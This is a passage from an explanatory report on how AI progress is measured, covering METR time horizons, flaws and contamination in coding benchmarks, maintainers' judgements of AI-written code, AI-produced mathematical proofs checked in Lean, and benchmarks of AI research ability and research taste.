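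The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are probably too high, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

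Another error instead makes the horizons too short. METR takes its times from people who succeeded, and those who gave up or failed might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. They could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

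The shape of the curve also distorts the estimates. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but models occasionally do. Fitting these failures requires flattening the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The 50% figures for the best models are therefore probably somewhat too high and the 80% figures too low.

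Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models, they estimated how difficulty for AI varies with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth measured since 2023 may have been unusually easy. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

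### Newcomers, maintainers and messy work

METR times people who have never seen the code before. It says that its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who knew the project would usually be faster. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

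This makes a big difference to what a horizon means inside a company. If the same ratio held for longer work, an agent with a 16-hour horizon (two working days) by contractors' times could still fail half the time at jobs that take an experienced maintainer between one and three hours.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, the models did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

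The trend on messier tasks was similar, however, with no sign of a plateau. If that pattern holds, messiness delays when agents can do a given kind of work but does not stop progress. The evidence is limited, because even the messiest tasks in the study were scored automatically, and Kwa and colleagues did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

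*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between test tasks and real ones is too large for the horizon to be a useful guide. It compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from inside two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam inferred the horizons of newer models from a general index of AI ability, so these are not METR's measurements. The difference between contractors and maintainers could also explain much of the gap, if the companies' figures are based on staff who know the code. But even if that difference accounted for a factor of 18, the extrapolated horizons would still be about twice as long as the companies'. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

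METR's November update addressed the problem of messiness with tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came much closer to the required standard than models from a year earlier. Such scoring is slow, and experts can disagree about what makes a good answer. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

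## Software benchmarks and whether passing code is usable code

The coding scores that AI companies publish with each new model are simpler than METR's time horizons, which take hundreds of timed attempts to estimate. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Usually a program runs tests on the model's code, and the score is the percentage of problems on which the code passes. Software maintainers look for more than passing tests, and they would have rejected much of the passing code that agents wrote in 2024 and 2025.

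### How a repository benchmark works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each project keeps its files and a record of every change in a repository, where users report faults as "issues". Anyone with a fix can propose it in a pull request, and a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project) decides whether to merge it into the main code. SWE-bench uses issues that people have already resolved, so each one comes with a known fix and the tests that the programmer wrote for it.

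One benchmark problem comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's rule for valid usernames accepted names ending in a line break, and the human fix changed one symbol in each of two lines. The steps below follow OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It does not see the tests.
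2. The agent finds the username rule among Django's files and edits it.
3. The benchmark software runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass on a correct fix. Such a test might try a username ending in a line break and check that Django refuses it.
4. The software also runs tests that passed before the change, to make sure that the agent hasn't broken anything else.
5. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

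The software doesn't compare the agent's code with the human fix, so in principle any change that behaves correctly will pass, even if it is badly written.

### From single functions to whole projects

The best-known earlier benchmark was HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has 164 short exercises. Each gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. SWE-bench was far harder because the model first had to find the right place in a large program to make a change. The best model in the original study solved about 2% of the problems.

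Some of that difficulty was unfair. Descriptions left out details that the tests required, and some tests could fail because of the computer's setup. OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro later required longer and more realistic changes. FrontierCode, from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, requires code that a maintainer would merge.

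METR (2026) gives the early 2025 range in the table below, and R&D World (2026) collected the June 2026 scores from the companies' reports on their own models. The FrontierCode scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Complete one function | 28.8% in 2021 | About 90% in 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix an issue in an open-source project | 40–52% in early 2025 | 95.5% in June 2026 |
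| SWE-bench Pro | Make a longer change to a project | 23.3% in late 2025 | 80.3% in June 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Make a change that a maintainer would merge | 32.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Some benchmarks get harder while keeping their names. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests agents on tasks done through a computer's command line. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 in June 2026, but by September OpenAI was reporting results on version 4.0, where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, according to InfoQ (2026). Because the versions differ, Astra's lower score doesn't mean it is the weaker model.

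GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. These comparisons are imperfect because Anthropic lists Gemini's result at medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2's at extra-high effort. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on another coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%.

### Saturation, leaked answers and faulty tests

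A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that the differences between them mean little. Claude Mythos 5 beat Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified by 95.5% to 93.9%, a difference of eight problems out of 500. Both scores are also higher than a model could easily have reached legitimately.

OpenAI examined 138 Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue didn't mention. In one problem from Pylint, a code-checking tool, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so an agent that writes the same function under another name fails. Other tests checked fixes that the issue didn't describe. A problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but the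 original programmer fixed three at once and the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, but that amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and failed those 82 would score about 84%. To reach 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of them. A very capable model may guess some of the missing requirements from a project's naming conventions, but leaked answers probably account for some of these passes.

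Leaks, which researchers call contamination, are hard to avoid because AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, over 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix for the Django username problem, with the correct line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes.

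OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found fewer leaks in Pro and no model that could recite a complete fix. It has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 27.4%, and experienced engineers put it at 34.1%.

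Some of these faults help the model, because the tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. That was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Excluding those tasks leaves 23 to 25% of all tasks on which a correct solution may fail. A model that failed all of these and passed everything else would score about 76%, below the record of 80.3%. Better models must still account for most of the rise from 23.3%, since the faults were there from the start, but the last few points are hard to interpret.

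### What maintainers thought of passing code

Better tests would fix some of these problems, but tests check only what code does. METR therefore asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review changes as if they were deciding whether to merge them. The AI-written changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

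The maintainers reviewed 296 AI changes covering 95 issues, of which 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failures to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. That had happened on only one of 27 issues. METR also mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of those, so part of any rejection rate reflects how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were.

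METR's figures imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 21%, rejecting roughly six in ten of the passing changes. METR then adjusted for the human fixes by dividing the acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work was accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. This narrows the average gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, about half of the passing changes were not good enough to merge.

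The maintainers gave three main reasons:

- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke other code.
- The change did not properly fix the issue, even though it had passed the tests.

Newer models failed in less serious ways. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

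METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer objects. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. Other conditions favored the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which real projects often require, and the human fixes to these issues changed only about 17 lines on average, which leaves less room for bad design than a larger change would.

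It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers is closing. Acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when counting only models that were the best of their time. The newest models in the study were also more than a year old by December 2026.

### Putting quality into the score

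Newer benchmarks include some of what maintainers look for. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what would count as mergeable in their own projects. Cognition says FrontierCode's marking wrongly passes bad code 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's, but the company has a commercial interest because its own product competes in this field.

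The marking combines tests with a weighted list of requirements, some of which are "blockers". According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an attempt that fails any blocker scores zero, and the result is the average of five attempts. For example, an agent that meets 90% of the requirements three times and fails a blocker twice gets 54%. If version 2.0 uses the same method, Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% is not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge.

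Senior SWE-Bench reports two scores, which makes the effect of quality easier to see. The "basic" rate leaves out taste and design, and the "tasteful" rate includes them. The figures come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), and the last column divides the tasteful rate by the basic rate.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
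| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic rate but last on the tasteful rate, so a company choosing a model by test results alone would pick the model whose code needs the most rework. METR had found a similar weakness in GPT-5. The same share of Claude Fable 5's and Claude Opus 4.8's solutions meet the tasteful standard, so Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 because it solves more problems.

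Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids leaked answers by using companies' private code. The tasks include getting bills right, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result in September 2026, at 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, each worth ten percentage points, so a different selection could easily change the score.

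### Enormous jobs with easy checks

Agents do much better when they can check the result as they go, even on very large jobs. Stripe, a payments company, used Claude Fable 5 for a migration, which replaces one way of doing something with another throughout a program's code, in a program of 50 million lines. Anthropic reports that the model finished in a day and that a whole team would have needed more than two months by hand.

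A company reported this success and the model's seller published it, and the two months are an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. But the result is plausible, because a migration requires many edits and relatively few decisions. The program should behave the same afterwards, so existing tests can catch many of the mistakes. Greenblatt thinks that AIs can now often do massive software tasks when the results are easy to verify.

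The clearest case is a computer-checked proof, which is written much like a program. Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.2, wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in this form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The software checks every step, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is elegant or trust the agent's account of it.

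Long jobs also depend on memory. Older agents relied on summaries of their earlier work when their input filled up. GPT-6 Astra can also keep notes and search that work for details such as a requirement or a test result from much earlier in the job.

Programming contests have equally clear rules, on a smaller scale. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students have five hours to write programs that pass hidden tests, and each problem states exactly what the program must do. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at that year's world finals, while the best human team solved 11. Contest programs can be very hard to write, but no one has to maintain them after the contest. METR's maintainers rejected many of the fixes to ordinary issues written by GPT-5, which also came out in 2025.

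### Before the issue and after the merge

Benchmarks cover the middle of a software engineer's job well: finding the relevant code, changing it and checking that it works. FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench also cover part of code review. Benchmarks don't cover noticing a problem, deciding it is worth solving or describing it, because somebody has already done this before the task begins.

Deciding what code should do takes substantial work. OpenAI notes that maintainers and contributors often settle the details of a change in long discussions, so the written issue may not match the final code and tests. This explains many of the faulty benchmark tasks. People had worked out the missing requirements together, and an agent given only the issue had no one to ask. In a company, an engineer would also have to find out what customers need and might conclude that the feature isn't worth building.

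After code is merged, someone has to keep it running, repair faults that appear months later and adapt it as the rest of the program changes. None of these benchmarks follows a change for that long. A maintainer who rejects confusing code is predicting it will cause trouble later, so METR's study measures maintenance only through reviewers' expectations.

An Automated Coder would also have to do the maintenance, or the company would still need its engineers. But it might not need to satisfy today's maintainers. METR points out that projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. If agents also do the repairs, it may matter less that people find the code hard to read, provided the agents can still change it safely.

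## What progress in mathematics shows about autonomous research

Forecasters watch mathematics closely mainly because a proof that passes every check is correct, whereas code that passes its tests can still be bad. Mathematics also has many problems that people have failed to solve for decades, so a model cannot simply have memorised the answers. Proofs test long chains of reasoning too, because they can run to hundreds of pages in which one wrong step ruins the result. AI research has only some of these features, so people disagree about how much they can infer about it from the mathematical results of 2026.

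### From right answers to checked proofs

Mathematics is easiest to check when the answer is a number, because a program can compare it with the correct one. But a model can reach the right number by a bad argument, just as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Most research mathematics ends in a proof, and until recently only experts could check proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

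Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checked proofs, removes most of that work. What Lean checks is the theorem as written in the code, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that introduces mathematicians to Lean, gives this example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n > 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In Lean it is false, and so impossible to prove, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass Lean's check.

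Anyone relying on a Lean proof therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Each of these checks can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

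Lean's checks can also serve as the training signal in reinforcement learning. A model can write thousands of attempted proofs of a statement, and Lean rejects every attempt that contains an error, so no expert has to read them. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on millions of problems.

A checker is as useful after training as during it. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 22 attempts it has a 90% chance of at least one success, and the checker can identify a correct proof. Without a checker, someone would have to find one among up to 21 plausible failures. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that works this way, with language models proposing proof strategies and Lean verifying each step. By May 2026 it had solved nine open problems posed by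 the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI tends to advance first on verifiable tasks because checking helps both when the model is trained and when it is used.

### From the Olympiad to 372 open problems

Competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, have two days to write proofs for six problems, each worth up to seven points. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with what Scientific American described as a general-purpose reasoning model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In July 2026 AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on that year's problems.

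Olympiad organizers choose problems that have known solutions and that a talented teenager can solve in a few hours, whereas there is no assurance that anyone can solve an open problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems in August 2026. The model's search for solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total at list prices. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote the Lean proofs.

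On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. They fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Most results took a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

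OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, counting the failures. That is still very little computing for a problem that specialists had been unable to solve.

The quality of the checking varied. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof. It repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics. They found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never said that the code proved more.

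Mathematicians still supplied the questions, having spent decades identifying these problems, stating them precisely and arguing about which ones mattered. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems that also relies on mathematicians' opinions to rate each problem's significance.

### Who did what on the most famous problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, and people had solved only one of them before 2026. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a second by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. The result followed years of human work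 on related equations. In 2013, according to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a promising case of breakdown in a cylinder of fluid.

The October result on quantum Yang–Mills theory needed much more human checking. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026) traces theories of this type to a proposal from 1954. Physicists use them to describe forces between particles, but had never proved that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI's model constructed the theory and produced a Lean proof that it exists. Five outside experts then spent about a month establishing what the model had proved. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

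The formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rested on. The result settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

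The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It says that the important zeros of a certain function (the inputs where it equals zero) all lie on one line. If so, the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most about the square root of x, leaving aside slower-growing factors. One of OpenAI's October papers had proved a weaker bound of about x^(7/8). For the primes below 10¹⁶, that bound allows an error of about 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million under the full hypothesis.

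Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Alpöge released it with a four-page note and no conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Claude's explanation of it is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

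According to Alpöge, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the human contribution was the initial direction. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. Claude also suggested the length of a chain of mathematical operations that the argument needed, a choice Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The timeline in the note starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the work took about six weeks.

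Verifying the proof took one day. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Earlier in the year, Lean had a bug that could have let a false proof through, but two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept one. These checks do not verify the division of labour, for which the main evidence is an Anthropic employee's word.

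### What forecasters had expected

In early 2022, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their odds that an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI reached that milestone in July 2025.

The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were further off. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecasting site still had a solution arriving in the 2040s, and just before the announcement its forecast had moved only to 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many users do not update their entries, so informed people probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, but not nearly as early as 2026. Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

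Even specialists had little warning. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although Anthropic reported that the model had raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a reasonable reading of the August paper, but it was out of date within three months.

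These cases could mislead, since people hear more about the problems AI has solved than about the 90% of OpenAI's list on which it made no reported progress. Yudkowsky replies that the Riemann hypothesis is different because, over three decades, people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That answers the charge of picking favourable examples afterwards, but it doesn't show that they were right about what the sign would mean.

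### Does the result carry over to AI development?

Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, also considers whether the proof is a "coal mine canary".

The best direct evidence for the inference comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from May 2025 that works on both mathematics and AI software. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in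 the other eight.

The same method made parts of Google's AI development more efficient. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code for training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a future AI chip and found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Later models have done much better on small tests of this kind, such as the one in which Claude made training code run 52 times as fast.

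The gap between 23% and 1% implies that the code AlphaEvolve improved took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve's gains matter to a company that spends billions on computing, but they come from tasks with a clear score that somebody had already chosen as worth improving.

Lean returns the same result every time it checks a given proof, but much of AI research relies on less reliable scores. Suppose a new training method raises a model's test score by 0.3 percentage points on average, while scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A researcher would need about 23 runs with each method, old and new, to make the gain twice as large as its standard error. Those 46 runs would show whether the new method helps only for that size of model.

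Failure is also more expensive in AI development. OpenAI could tolerate failing on nine problems in ten because each attempt took a few hours of computing and a failed attempt did no harm. A company cannot afford that failure rate in full-size training runs, so it has to drop most ideas beforehand, based on small experiments and judgement. AI agents could help by designing cheaper experiments, but the company would still need the chips to run them, however well the agents reason.

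Mathematics also has a ready-made list of important questions, while AI researchers have to decide what to try next, and no program can check whether a direction is good. But the Riemann proof is some evidence that the two fields differ less than this suggests. Claude had to judge which approaches were promising before it had a finished argument that Lean could check. If Claude learned to make such choices by training on results that a computer could check, it may have picked up part of the research taste that AI development requires. It would then have to apply that taste in a field where testing an idea can take months and the result is rarely as conclusive as a proof.

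## Whether AI can do research and judge what is worth researching

An automated research intern, in OpenAI's sense, carries out research that someone else has defined. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the best people in the field at deciding what to work on. In 2026 tests, AI agents beat experts at running experiments towards a fixed goal, but most leading models did no better than chance at telling which of two research proposals an expert would prefer.

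### Three tests of carrying out research

METR's RE-Bench and OpenAI's MLE-bench and PaperBench are the best-known tests of whether an agent can do research that people assign to it.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | Scoring | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | Seven machine-learning problems, each with a weak working solution and a scoring program | 0 for the starting solution, 1 for METR's own strong solution | 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts |
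| MLE-bench (2024) | 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with 24 hours for each | Share of contests in which the agent would have won a medal | The contests' original rankings |
| PaperBench (2025) | 20 research papers without their code | Weighted share of 8,316 requirements met in reproducing the papers' results | Machine-learning PhDs, given 48 hours on a few of the papers |

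In one RE-Bench problem, the agent must use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger run that it cannot carry out. In PaperBench, the agent must write all the code for a paper's experiments, and a separate language model grades the result against a checklist.

Early agents started fast and then stalled. With two hours per RE-Bench problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. On three PaperBench papers, OpenAI's o1 led human PhDs at first, but the PhDs finished with 41.4% and o1 with 26.6%. The best agent on the full set of papers, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the contests.

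Newer models keep finding improvements for longer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report that 21% of GPT-5's runs on their research tasks improved after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. They also cite METR's July 2026 finding that agents are nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on some optimisation problems similar to those at leading companies.

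RE-Bench is probably close to saturated as a pass-or-fail test. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on its tasks that the results raised METR's estimate of the model's time horizon by several hours. MLE-bench was further from saturation in early 2026, when the best systems on its public leaderboard were winning medals in just over 60% of its Kaggle contests. Some of that progress may come from leaked answers, because many winning Kaggle solutions are public. On PaperBench, an agent can outscore the PhDs while still missing more than half the marks, so outscoring them would not mean the test is close to saturated.

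In all three benchmarks, a person has chosen the problem and the measure of success. The scores also mix two skills, since an agent can fail by having a poor idea or by writing poor code for a good one.

### Research taste

Research taste is the skill of choosing and interpreting research. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it.

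Taste matters so much in AI research because experiments use scarce chips. If one researcher's experiments succeed one time in ten and another's one time in twenty, the second needs twice as much computing power to get the same number of successes. Better taste therefore has much the same effect as more chips, which is why some forecasting models include it as a parameter.

AI's judgement of what is worth researching is hard to test. One test has models rank finished papers by how influential they became, but a model may already know which papers succeeded, so a test of judgement about the future needs another standard. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the experiments that models proposed and measured the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, compared models' opinions of proposals with those of experienced researchers.

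### Choosing experiments towards a fixed goal

Jaffe and Sherburn, who had both worked on MLE-bench and PaperBench, separated taste from programming in TasteVal by dividing the work between two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Human experts used the same Coder, so nobody could gain an advantage by programming better.

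The eight tasks are secret, to keep the answers out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused example. It starts with about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including pages full of spam and cookie notices. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens to train a small model, which should predict good text in all nine languages equally well. An equal share for each language would be about 55.5 million tokens, but Zulu has only 12 million. The Researcher could repeat the Zulu text four or five times, or repeat it less and give the space to other languages. It also has to decide how strictly to filter each language, and each experiment uses up part of the budget.

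That budget is 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the whole attempt must finish within 120 hours. After each experiment the Researcher sees a score on practice data, but the final score comes from separate test data.

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert's best result took the full 40 hours and a model matches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead, and the multiplier is below 1.

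Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to matching in about 17 hours a result that took the expert 40. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The human standard on each task was the best expert attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts in total, so this was usually the best of about three people. Beating that standard is impressive, but a Superhuman AI Researcher has to match the best researcher at a leading company.

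The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If one ignores computing and considers only the quality of the final results, the doubling time has been about 14.6 months throughout. These figures are compatible because research usually has diminishing returns. If an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a slightly better researcher can reach the same score in half the time without finishing with a much higher one.

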